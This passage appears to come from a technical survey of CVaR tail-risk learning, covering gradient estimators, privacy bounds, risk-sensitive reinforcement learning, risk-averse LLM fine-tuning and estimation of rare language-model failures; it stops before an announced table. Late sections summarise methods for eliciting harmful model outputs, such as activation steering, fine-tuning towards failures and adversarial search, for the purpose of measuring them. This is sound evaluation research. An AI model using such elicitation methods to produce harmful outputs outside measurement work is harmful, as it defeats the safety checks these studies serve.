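Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that objectives such as CVaR may amplify outliers, and they use a different kind of robustness. Their test-time adversary can move data points by a limited average distance instead of reweighting them. For the linear models they study, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so the objective does not involve a small tail fraction. During training,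 a robust mean estimator limits the effect of corrupted inputs. If the loss is convex with bounded slope and the inputs have bounded covariance, the error is of order √η, with no factor of 1/α. The method avoids CVaR's sensitivity to outliers because it solves a different problem, and it does not control the worst 1% of losses.

Telling a real extreme loss from a recording error takes information beyond its size, such as a repeated measurement, a physical limit or the original document. At α = 0.01, a sample of 10,000 has only 100 tail records, few enough to check by hand. But checking only these records will miss real extremes that were mistakenly recorded as ordinary losses.

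### When one example changes the chosen model

Even if every record is correct, one example can determine which model a learner picks. Mulumudi and colleagues construct two models for which this happens with probability of order n^(1−p), up to logarithmic factors. The losses in their construction have a finite moment of order p, where p is between 1 and 2, but no finite moment of higher order.

In one version of the construction, with n = 10,000, α = 0.01 and p = 1.5, model A has zero loss on 99.2% of examples and a heavy-tailed loss on the rest. Model B also has zero loss on the 99.2%. On the rest, its loss is 4,999 lower than A's where A's loss is between 10,000 and 20,000, and 1 higher everywhere else. Examples in that range are so rare that A has the lower true CVaR, by about 0.8.

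A typical sample has about 80 non-zero losses. If exactly one of them is in the exceptional range, B's total loss is about 4,920 below A's and its estimated CVaR is lower by 49, so the learner chooses B. If that one example is replaced with a zero, the learner chooses A.

This construction demonstrates fragility under heavy tails, which average-loss training shares. Both models have zero loss on more than 99% of examples, so CVaR equals the mean loss divided by α, in the population and in nearly every sample. A learner who minimises the average loss therefore compares the same two totals and switches models on the same samples. The abstract presents the fragility as a limitation of CVaR decisions, and the paper contrasts it with training on average loss.

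The probability is also very small in this version, about one in 1.5 million, because the order n^(1−p) omits a factor of roughly α as well as the logarithms. Because the losses depend on n, a larger sample moves the exceptional range further out and increases B's advantage there. The result therefore does not describe one fixed pair of models as data accumulate.

In more ordinary cases, a single example can affect CVaR more than it affects the mean. With the index-1.5 loss, 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, a loss of 1,000 raises the CVaR estimate by about 10, and 27% of samples contain a loss at least that large. This could make the model look worse than one whose true CVaR is slightly higher and easy to estimate. Raising the mean by 10 takes a loss of 100,000, and about 0.03% of samples contain one that large. The difference is smaller in relative terms, since an increase of 10 is about 15%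 of the CVaR. Raising the mean by 15% takes a loss of about 4,600, and 3% of samples contain a loss that large.

### The price of privacy

Differential privacy deliberately limits the influence of single records. A learning method satisfies it with privacy parameter β if changing any one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^β. A smaller β means stronger privacy. A standard way to achieve this is to add random noise in proportion to the largest change that one record can cause, divided by β. For losses between 0 and B, the noise in a CVaR estimate is therefore about

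B/(βnα),

compared with B/(βn) for the mean. With 10,000 records and α = 0.01, the noise is about 1% of B at β = 1 and 10% of B at β = 0.1. The worst-case sampling error is of order B/√(nα), or 10% of B before constants, so privacy becomes the larger problem only when β falls below about 0.1.

Mansouri proves that no private method can avoid an error of this order. The proof compares a loss that is always 0 with one that equals B with probability about 1/(βn), assuming this is below α. Their CVaRs differ by about B/(βnα). A typical sample from the second distribution has only about 1/β nonzero records, and changing that many records can alter a private estimator's output probabilities by at most a constant factor. The estimator therefore gives similar answers for both distributions. When the learner chooses among N models, the privacy error grows in proportion to log N. For convex losses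 with bounded slope and d parameters, it grows roughly as √d.

Heavy-tailed losses have no finite bound B, so a learner who uses this method must cap them first. A cap of (Mβn)^(1/p) balances the bias from capping against the noise. The resulting error is of order (1/α)M^(1/p)(βn)^(−(p−1)/p), the same order as the error from about 1/β corrupted records. For the index-1.5 loss with 10,000 examples, β = 1 and a cap of 1,000, the CVaR is 64.6. The noise averages 10, in addition to a bias of 6.3 and a standard error of 9.6.

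## Training with stochastic gradients

Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of training examples, computes how the objective on that batch changes with the parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the objective. A batch can contain few or no tail examples even when the full dataset has enough. At α = 0.01, a dataset of 10,000 examples has 100 tail losses, but a batch of 32 has 0.32 on average.

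### The CVaR gradient

In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, each example contributes (L − θ)₊/α. If its loss is below the threshold θ, this contribution is zero and stays zero when the parameters change slightly, so the example has no effect on the update. If its loss is above θ, its gradient counts 1/α times. For a batch of b examples, the gradient estimate is

(1/(bα)) × Σ ∇Lᵢ, summed over the examples with Lᵢ > θ.

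When θ equals the VaR, this estimate's expected value is the average gradient in the tail, which is the gradient of CVaR. The VaR changes as the model changes, but the formula is flat in θ at its minimum, so a small change in the VaR has no first-order effect.

With a tail fraction of α = 0.01 and a batch size of b = 32, a batch contains no tail example with probability 0.99³², or about 72%, and the model is not updated. Most of the other batches contain a single tail example, whose gradient is weighted by 100/32, or about 3.1, instead of the usual 1/32. A batch needs 299 examples to include a tail example 95% of the time. When Curi and colleagues trained neural networks this way with ordinary learning rates, the calculation usually overflowed. Smaller learning rates prevented this but slowed training.

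In the standard analysis for convex losses, the number of gradients needed is proportional to the average squared length of a single-example gradient estimate. If all gradients are equally long, this average is 1/α times as large for CVaR as for the mean, because only a share α of the examples contributes and their squared lengths are multiplied by 1/α². The ratio is larger for squared error because examples with larger losses also have longer gradients. For a model that predicts one constant, the derivative of the squared error is twice the error, so its square is four times the loss and the ratio becomes CVaR/(α × E[L]). For Pareto losses this equals VaR/α, which is 464 at index 3 and about 2,150 at index 1.5 when α = 0.01.

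The ratio at index 1.5 is finite even though the loss has infinite variance, because the gradient grows only as the square root of the loss and so has index 3. If the parameters stay in a bounded set, stochastic gradient descent can therefore reduce the excess CVaR as 1/√T over T steps, while an estimate of CVaR from n samples converges only as n^(−1/3). The algorithm uses loss values only to compare them with the threshold, so the size of an extreme loss affects it only through the gradient. Some heavy-tailed problems lack this advantage because the gradient has the same tail index as the loss, for example when a parameter multiplies the loss.

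### Averaging each batch's own CVaR

The gradient estimate needs a threshold. The simplest method takes it from each batch, by computing the batch's CVaR and following that gradient. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse this method and point out that when a batch has at most 1/α examples, its CVaR is its largest loss. Every step then updates the model, but the updates no longer minimise the right objective. In 72% of batches of 32, even the largest loss lies outside the worst 1% of the distribution.

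For exponential losses with mean 1, the largest loss in a batch of 32 has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32 = 4.06, while the true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.61. Averaging over more batches does not reduce the gap, because the expected gap is the same for every batch. The table gives the average batch CVaR at α = 0.01 for three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Exponential | Pareto, index 3 | Pareto, index 1.5 |
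|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.06 | 4.31 | 27.1 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 6.29 | 57.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.56 | 6.89 | 63.9 |
| True CVaR | 5.61 | 6.96 | 64.6 |

At a batch size of 32, the average batch CVaR is 72% of the true value for the exponential loss and 42% for the heavier Pareto loss. As the batch size grows from 100 to 1,000, the bias falls about tenfold in all three columns. This matches a bound by Levy and colleagues, in which the bias falls as 1/b if the quantiles of the loss change smoothly near the VaR. Without this condition, they prove a slower rate of B/√(αb) for losses between 0 and B. A loss that equals 1 on exactly 1% of examples shows how large the bias can be. Its CVaR is 1, but its average batch CVaR at b = 32 is only 0.28.

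A biased estimate can still lead to the right model if the bias is the same for every model, but models with different tails have different biases, so training can favour the wrong one. For example, in batches of 32, a model with the exponential loss looks better than a model that always has a loss of 5, although the exponential model's true CVaR is higher. Levy and colleagues found that the bias did little harm in practice. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using ImageNet photographs in one experiment and a mixture of handwritten and typed digits in the other. For CVaR, the final objective was close to optimal with almost every batch size above 10. The bias in the objective's value was as large as their theory predicted, but the models that minimised the biased and true objectives were more similar than the researchers had expected.

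### Learning the threshold with the model

The algorithm can keep θ as an extra parameter and update it along with the model, instead of computing a new threshold in each batch. For a fixed θ, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is an ordinary average over examples, so its batch gradients are unbiased at any batch size.

The derivative with respect to the threshold θ is 1 for an example below θ and 1 − 1/α for one above it. At α = 0.01, with one example per step, each loss below θ lowers it by one unit and each loss above θ raises it by 99 units. These movements balance when 1% of losses are above θ, which makes θ the VaR. With batches of 32, 72% of batches still leave the model unchanged, so this method removes the bias but not the variance.

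A poorly set threshold also disrupts training. The mean squared weight on an example is P(L > θ)/α², which is 1/α when θ is at the VaR but up to 1/α² when θ is so low that most losses exceed it. If θ is too high, no loss exceeds it and the model stops learning until θ has drifted down, one unit at a time. This can happen whenever the model improves faster than the threshold falls.

Levy and colleagues derive a guarantee for joint training that covers even the worst thresholds, so the number of gradients it requires grows as 1/α². Starting θ near the initial model's VaR should avoid much of this computation, as long as θ adjusts quickly enough as the losses change during training.

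### Adaptive sampling and multilevel batches

Curi and colleagues' algorithm, ADA-CVaR, changes which examples enter the batch by treating training as a game between a sampler and a learner. The sampler starts by drawing all N training examples with equal probability. Each time it draws an example, it raises that example's weight according to its loss, but no example's probability can exceed about 1/(αN). The learner takes an ordinary gradient step on the sampled examples. As the sampler concentrates on the tail, almost every step uses a tail example, so no gradient needs to be multiplied by 100.

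In one comparison on image classification, ADA-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy after 7 passes through the data, and ordinary training reached it after 9. A smoothed version of the joint-threshold method took 21 passes, and the unsmoothed version never exceeded 70%. Each pass took about the same time for all four methods. In another test, Curi and colleagues made the test set's majority class only 10% of the training examples. Logistic regression trained with ADA-CVaR then had the highest test accuracy.

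Levy and colleagues keep uniform sampling and remove most of the batch bias with a multilevel method. The method computes the batch CVaR gradient on a small batch and adds a correction from a larger batch of random size, where each doubling of the size is half as likely as the one before. The correction is the gradient on the larger batch minus the average gradient on its two halves, divided by the probability of choosing that size. On average, the small-batch gradient plus the correction equals the expected gradient for the largest batch. With a smallest batch of 32 and a largest of 8,192, a step uses 288 examples on average but has the same bias as a batch of 8,192.

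They prove that this method needs on the order of 1/(αε²) gradients to bring the excess CVaR below ε, and that no method using random examples can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The table compares three methods for α = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a million training examples, with constants and logarithms omitted.

| Method | Order of gradient count | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| All training data at every step | N/ε² | 400 million |
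| Joint learning of the threshold | 1/(α²ε²) | 4 million |
| Multilevel batches | 1/(αε²) | 40,000 |

For the mean objective, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs 1/ε², or 400.

In the experiments, however, plain batches worked better than the multilevel method, whose corrections are rare and large. Using all the data at every step took 27 to 36 times as much work as plain batches of 50 to 5,000 examples to get within 2% of the best objective on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on the digits. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, robust training raised accuracy by about four percentage points and reduced log loss by 5–10%, but average accuracy fell by about one point and average log loss rose by up to 10%.

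The theory in both papers assumes bounded losses. Unbounded losses could be a serious problem for ADA-CVaR because its sampler increases weights exponentially with the loss, so a single extreme record's weight could reach the cap immediately.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping is a common defence against extreme gradients. *Tight Lower Bounds and Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2025) defines it as shortening any gradient longer than a chosen level to that level while keeping its direction. This limits how far one extreme example can move the model.

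*Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) studies gradient clipping for smooth convex objectives whose gradient noise has a power-law tail of index p between 1 and 2. After K steps, the error is of order K^(−(p−1)/p) with high probability, the same exponent as for estimating a heavy-tailed mean. If the clipping levels are prescribed in advance, training reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the clipping bias, and a lower bound shows that this error is unavoidable at those levels.

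These results are for general objectives. For CVaR, the noise can be up to 1/α times as large. At α = 0.01 and p = 1.5, that means up to 100 times the noise, and offsetting a 100-fold increase takes a million times as many steps, the same factor as in the minimax sample sizes. CVaR may also not be smooth, so Levy and colleagues smooth it by adding a small KL penalty to the adversary in the reweighting form. A penalty with coefficient λ changes the objective by at most λ log(1/α), or 4.6λ at α = 0.01.

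Clipping can also change how much of the tail the model trains on. Suppose the algorithm updates the threshold θ one example at a time and clips its gradient at 10. A loss above θ then raises θ by 10 units instead of 99, while a loss below still lowers it by one. These movements balance when one loss in 11 is above θ, so the model trains on the worst 9% instead of the worst 1%. With batches of 32 and a clipping level of 1, θ settles where half the batches contain a loss above it, which is the worst 2.1%. An optimiser that used only the sign of the gradient would settle at the same point. The threshold's gradient is better left unclipped, because it never exceeds 1/α in size and so has no heavy tail.

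Gradients with respect to the model's parameters can be heavy-tailed, and clipping them reduces the influence of the worst losses most. If gradient length is proportional to the loss, clipping each example's gradient before applying the factor 1/α has the same proportional effect as capping the losses. At a tail index of 1.5, a clipping threshold equivalent to a loss cap of 100 removes 7% of the average gradient for the mean objective but 31% for CVaR. If all tail gradients instead had the same length, clipping them would only have the effect of lowering the learning rate.

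*Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) proposes an alternative similar to median-of-means. The method averages gradients in blocks and uses the medoid, the block average closest overall to the others. For a broad class of symmetric noise distributions, the noise in the medoid has finite variance even if the noise in the original gradients does not. With asymmetric noise, the method needs a suitable reference point.

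At α = 0.01, 99% of CVaR gradients are zero, which makes their distribution very asymmetric. With blocks of 32 examples, about 72% of the block averages are exactly zero, so their medoid is usually zero too and the model does not learn. Each block needs at least 69 examples for more than half of the blocks to be expected to contain a tail example.

### Regret in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the outcomes a learner sees depend on its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The learner receives rewards instead of losses, so CVaR is the average of the lowest α share of returns, where a return is the total reward in one episode. The learner's regret over K episodes is the sum of the gaps between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy it used in each episode.

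In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) begin with a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses one of A actions in each of K episodes. For returns between 0 and 1, they prove that the smallest regret any learner can guarantee is of order √(AK/α), up to logarithms, where α is the fraction of worst returns that CVaR averages. With ten actions and α = 0.01, reducing average regret to 0.1 per episode takes about 100,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1,000 for the mean.

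Their lower bound comes from comparing two actions that return 1 on success and 0 on failure. The first fails with probability α and the second with probability α − ε. The worst α share of returns is all failures for the first action but includes a fraction ε/α of successes for the second, so their CVaRs differ by g = ε/α. Telling the two actions apart takes about α/ε² trials, which equals 1/(αg²), so the effective tail sample size nα again determines the difficulty.

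The matching algorithm chooses the action whose CVaR could plausibly be highest. It adds an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the learner tries an action more often. If the bonus were based only on the range of returns, regret would grow as 1/α. Wang and colleagues instead base it on the variance of the shortfall below the VaR, which is at most α for the same reason as with bounded losses, so regret grows only as 1/√α.

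In problems with several steps, the best next action can depend on the rewards so far. An agent close to the threshold may need to be cautious, while one that has already passed it can take any action without worsening the objective. The algorithm therefore includes the remaining distance to the threshold in the state. For S states, Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAK/α). Their upper bound matches it only if returns have a probability density that is never too low, and is otherwise larger by a factor of 1/√α.

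Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves that the same algorithm achieves √(SAK/α) without this condition. The algorithm picks its threshold b to maximise b − (estimated shortfall)/α. This expression is zero at b = 0, so its maximum is at least zero. The estimated shortfall at the chosen threshold is therefore at most αb, and so at most α. This limits the variance whether or not the chosen threshold is near the true VaR.

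The full bound has further terms that grow as 1/α. Chen's condition for these terms to become negligible is of order S²A²H⁴/α² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and α = 0.01, that is 250 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result settles the long-run dependence on α, but it is little help in estimating how much experience even a small problem needs. All of these bounds assume bounded returns, so they do not cover heavy tails.

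### When policy gradients ignore success

For larger problems, learners usually adjust a policy by gradient steps. The standard CVaR method runs N episodes and keeps the αN with the lowest returns. It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, with a larger reduction the further an episode's return fell below the batch's α-quantile. Because the method discards successful episodes, a policy that occasionally finds a good strategy does not learn to repeat it. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*.

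Learning stops when the worst returns are all equal. Suppose a policy fails 80% of the time, always with the same return. At α = 0.1, training uses only the two worst episodes in a batch of 20. Both are almost certainly failures, so their returns equal the quantile, and the shortfalls and the update are exactly zero. The update can be non-zero only if the batch contains at most one failure, which has a probability below one in a trillion.

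The objective itself is also flat here. As with classifiers whose error rate exceeds α, CVaR is the same whether the policy fails 80% or 50% of the time, so more episodes would not create a gradient. Greenberg and colleagues use a soft-risk schedule, which starts with a larger tail fraction and gradually lowers it to the target, so that successes count early in training. They also make difficult conditions more frequent, which requires some control over the environment.

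*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines the CVaR gradient with a second gradient for the average of the tail quantiles. CVaR equals this average, but the agent can learn quantiles step by step from every episode, including successful ones.

In one of their tests, an agent crosses a maze. The shortest route passes through a cell whose random reward has a standard deviation of 30. With α = 0.1 and 20 episodes per update, the standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the combined method quickly settled on the longer, safe route. In a simulated moon landing with α = 0.2, landing on the right half of the ground added a random reward with a standard deviation of 100. Only the combined method came close to always landing on the left, and it had the highest CVaR.

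Luo and Delage do not prove that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start, though its weight can shrink to zero during training. The tests used Gaussian random rewards, so they do not show how the method handles heavy tails.

Another method they tested, return capping, replaces every return above a threshold with the threshold. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula again. If the threshold is above the failures' common return, successes and failures receive different values, so the agent can learn. In the maze, the agent reached high returns but did not always find the safe route, even though the experimenters gave it the correct threshold. In most problems, the learner would also have to estimate that threshold.

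### Fine-tuning language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model by having it generate responses, scoring them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and making high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. This training usually maximises the average score, so many good responses can compensate for a rare harmful one.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a CVaR objective with a soft-risk schedule to GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to reduce rare toxic or negative outputs. The method, RA-RLHF, trains each model for one fixed tail fraction.

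*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution later. During training, the algorithm draws a prompt and a value of α, generates several responses and updates the model. A small network learns the threshold for each prompt and α. Responses above the threshold keep a constant weight instead of being discarded, so they also affect individual updates. Adding this constant does not change the expected gradient.

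The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table gives CVaR scores on a safety benchmark for two tail fractions. Higher scores mean less harmful responses.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
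| RA-RLHF trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Single model for all α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at α = 0.9, which is close to training on the average, gives a much worse tail at α = 0.2 than training at α = 0.1. The single model is only 0.05 or 0.06 better than the model trained at α = 0.1, which is within the standard deviation of about 0.2 across runs. Its flexibility might matter more for writing positive film reviews, where it scored 0.90 at α = 0.8, compared with 0.79 for the model trained at α = 0.1. This difference is also uncertain, because the standard deviations are 0.20 or more.

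The smallest tail fraction in these comparisons is 0.1, so the results provide little evidence about the worst 1% or 0.1% of responses. Liu and colleagues also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average over prompts. If a model responds badly every time to one prompt in a thousand, that prompt contributes only a thousandth of the objective. Covering rare prompts as well as rare responses would require computing CVaR over prompts and responses jointly.

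Some risk-sensitive fine-tuning encourages risk-taking instead. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a general algorithm that covers both CVaR and an entropic objective for rewards. With a positive tilt, the entropic objective favours responses with a small chance of a very high reward.

### Too little data or too little computation

Slow progress in CVaR training can come from too few gradient steps or too few distinct tail examples. These appear as separate terms in the guarantee for ADA-CVaR. For N training examples, T steps and losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues bound the expected excess CVaR on new data by three terms. The first, of order √(N log N/T), shrinks with more steps. The second is the error of the learner's optimiser. The third, of order 1/(α√N) up to logarithms, shrinks with more examples but does not depend on T.

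With N = 10,000, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 9 million single-example steps, ignoring constants, or 920 passes through the data. At α = 0.01, the third term is 1, which is the largest possible loss. Even the sharper minimax rate for bounded losses gives 0.1. A hundred passes produce 10,000 tail gradients, but most of them come from the same few hundred difficult examples.

Comparing training and held-out CVaR helps to tell the problems apart. If training CVaR is still falling, more steps or a better sampling method may help. If training CVaR is low but held-out CVaR is high, more passes over the data will not close the gap and can widen it, because the model may memorise the tail examples. This comparison is reliable only if the held-out set contains enough tail examples.

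The lower bound of Levy and colleagues also applies to the number of examples needed. It holds even if the learner can see each random example's loss under every possible model, so more computation on the same examples cannot overcome it. If each gradient uses a fresh example, 40,000 gradients require 40,000 examples.

A simulator can produce more data with more computation, because each new episode is a fresh sample. A language model can also generate as many responses as the available computation allows, and 10,000 responses to one prompt contain about 100 from the worst 1%. But their scores come from a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements. If those judgements included few severe failures, generating more responses gives a more precise estimate of the CVaR of the reward model's scores but doesn't correct errors in how the model scores harm.

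## Getting more information about rare extreme losses

When a dataset contains too few tail losses, a learner can collect new data where extreme losses are likely, extrapolate from the largest losses seen so far, or settle for an objective that depends less on the extremes.

### Failures missing from the sample

If a failure has a small probability p, it will not appear in 1/p independent trials about 37% of the time, because (1 − p)^(1/p) is close to 1/e. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. Ten thousand trials without a failure are therefore still consistent, at that confidence level, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

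Even failures that rare can dominate CVaR. A failure with loss c and probability p below α contributes pc/α to CVaR if it falls in the tail. At α = 0.01, a failure with a loss of 1,000 that occurs 3 times in 10,000 contributes 30. Unless the loss is bounded, no number of trials without a failure can bound CVaR from above.

A small test can miss much of a language model's harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

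*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents in use by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. Its tests include 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts. If all 9,000 were safe, the failure rate on those prompts could still be one in 3,000, or about 333 failures per million queries.

A count of zero failures also cannot show whether a model has improved. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B for code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Batches of 2,000 responses typically contained no failures before or after fine-tuning on secure code. It took a few hundred thousand responses to establish that fine-tuning had lowered the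 failure rate.

Reweighting the existing data, as CVaR training and adaptive sampling do, does not help, because an absent failure has no record to reweight.

### Sampling where the tail lies

Suppose a learner knows that one region of inputs has a probability of 5% and contains all of the worst 1% of losses. Sampling only from that region raises the share of tail examples from 1% to 20%, so the learner needs one-twentieth as many samples to get the same number of tail examples. CVaR at α = 0.01 for the full distribution equals CVaR at α = 0.2 within the region. For the index-3 Pareto loss, sampling only from the region reduces the variance of the estimate times the sample size n from 2,149 to 102.

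The learner must know the region's probability. If that probability is really 10%, the worst fifth of the region makes up 2% of all outcomes, and the estimate for the index-3 loss is at most about 5.5 instead of 7.0.

The learner must also know that no part of the tail lies outside the region. If a random fifth of the tail lies outside it, losses below the VaR take the place of the missing losses, and the estimate is at most 6.5. If the missing fifth consists of the largest losses, the estimate is at most 5.5. Apart from sampling error, this bias is always downward, because CVaR is the largest average loss over all the reweightings allowed in its worst-case form, and sampling only in the region is one of them.

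Taking some of the examples from outside the region helps check whether it misses part of the tail. If a fifth of the tail were outside, 1,000 examples from there would contain about two tail losses on average, with an 88% chance of at least one.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a new distribution that makes failures common. It then weights each outcome by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The weighted average is unbiased as long as every possible failure has a positive probability under the new distribution.

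Most work on language models estimates failure probabilities rather than CVaR. As with classification errors, CVaR is proportional to the failure rate if all failures have the same loss, other losses are zero and failures are rarer than α. If failures differ in loss, the sampled failures must also represent the kinds with the largest losses.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two sources. Suppose a share r of the N new samples are failures, and let D be the χ² divergence that measures how unevenly the new distribution has amplified different failures. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

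(1 − r + D) / (rN).

If the sampling method makes every failure more likely by the same factor, and half the samples are failures on average (r = 0.5), then 100 samples estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%, however rare failures were originally. For a one-in-a-million failure, direct sampling would need 100 million samples to reach the same precision.

Uneven amplification can ruin this advantage. Suppose a system fails in two equally likely ways, but 99% of the failures in the new samples are of the first kind. D is then about 24, and the variance is about 50 times what it would be with even amplification. About 61% of batches of 100 samples contain no failure of the second kind. In those batches, the estimate averages about half the true probability, and the error can't be detected from the observed failures' weights because they are all equal.

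The savings from importance sampling vary widely in practice. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that errors clustered on a few inputs. On one problem, 82% of the errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Their method learns from observed failures which inputs to sample more often, and mixes in ordinary sampling to keep the importance weights bounded.

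In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. In another case, the reduction rose from 3.7-fold when the model's answer was a majority vote of four attempts to 16-fold with 16 attempts, because voting removes scattered errors and leaves the repeatable ones. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, so the results provide little evidence about cases where even the first failure is hard to find.

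Angell and colleagues make harmful responses more common by adding a fixed steering vector to the model's internal activations. After reweighting to correct for the steering, their estimates matched direct ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the direct estimates used 10,000 responses per request, so a rate of one in 10,000 would be estimated from about one harmful response. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

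Yang and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested this method on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as a particular token appearing in a short text. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800, even counting the computation used for fine-tuning.

The method needed about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling to estimate the probability of three words appearing in a given order, which was 0.0026. In that series of tests, the two methods needed equal computation at a probability somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 33,000. The accuracy standard was loose, requiring only that 95% of estimates be within a factor of ten of the true value.

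Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities, and continue past the original model until failures are common. They extrapolate the logarithm of the failure rate back to the real models along a straight line. A single batch of about 1,000 labelled responses gives both the height and the slope of the line. The slope equals the average rate at which the log probability of a sampled failure changes as the reversal gets stronger.

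Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. Importance-sampling estimates from the same batches did well when failures took a single form. But on one coding task, the batch contained none of the failing programs seen in direct sampling, and the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. Other extrapolated estimates were further off, including one that was five times too high and another that was eight times too low.

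### Reaching the tail in stages

A tester can also break a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in 10,000, the tester finds the severity exceeded by the worst tenth of outcomes, generates new outcomes beyond that level, and repeats the process for four stages, whose probabilities multiply to 0.1⁴. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, or 4,000 in total, the relative standard error is 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 samples for the same precision. In practice, the new samples are modified copies of earlier ones, so they are correlated and the real error is larger.

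Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested 12 models, including two accessible only through prompts and responses, and obtained probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. The method makes its prompts by converting random points into tokens, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same artificial distribution. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

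*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies a similar idea while the model is writing. The method samples from the original model and periodically shifts sampling effort towards partial responses that look likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activations.

Staged methods need a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to failure. An agent either deletes important data or it doesn't, and Yang and colleagues point out that such an event may have no natural measure of progress. They also tested the sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly makes local changes to a response. The sampler was accurate for moderately rare events but found no instance of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

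### What a search for failures can add

Adversarial search deliberately changes inputs until the system fails. This is often the quickest way to find a failure, but it does not show how likely that failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use and can miss others.

The loss from a failure found this way is still informative. If the loss is 5,000 and 10,000 ordinary trials contained no such failure, that failure could contribute up to 150 to CVaR at α = 0.01. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that a search can also become a form of importance sampling. For this, the tester must be able to calculate the probability ratios.

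Adding the discovered failures to the training data without weights changes the objective. A hundred of them in a dataset of 10,000 would make up almost the entire worst 1%, whatever their real frequency. A simulator can also make dangerous conditions common. Weights can correct for the changed frequency, but not for errors in the simulated losses.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses beyond those in the sample. For a wide range of distributions, the excess of a loss over a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto law:

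P(L − u > y | L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale of the excesses and ξ, the tail exponent, is 1/a for a heavy tail. If a fraction ζ of losses exceeds u, then for any smaller tail fraction α

VaR = u + (β/ξ) × ((ζ/α)^ξ − 1)

CVaR = (VaR + β − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

The CVaR formula requires ξ to be below 1. For an exact Pareto tail, β equals ξu, and CVaR simplifies to u × (ζ/α)^ξ / (1 − ξ).

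Suppose 100 of 10,000 losses exceed u, and their estimated tail exponent is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. The table shows extrapolations from the 1% level to the 0.01% level, which only one loss in a sample this size exceeds on average. The exponents range from 0.4 to 0.6, two standard errors either side of the estimate.

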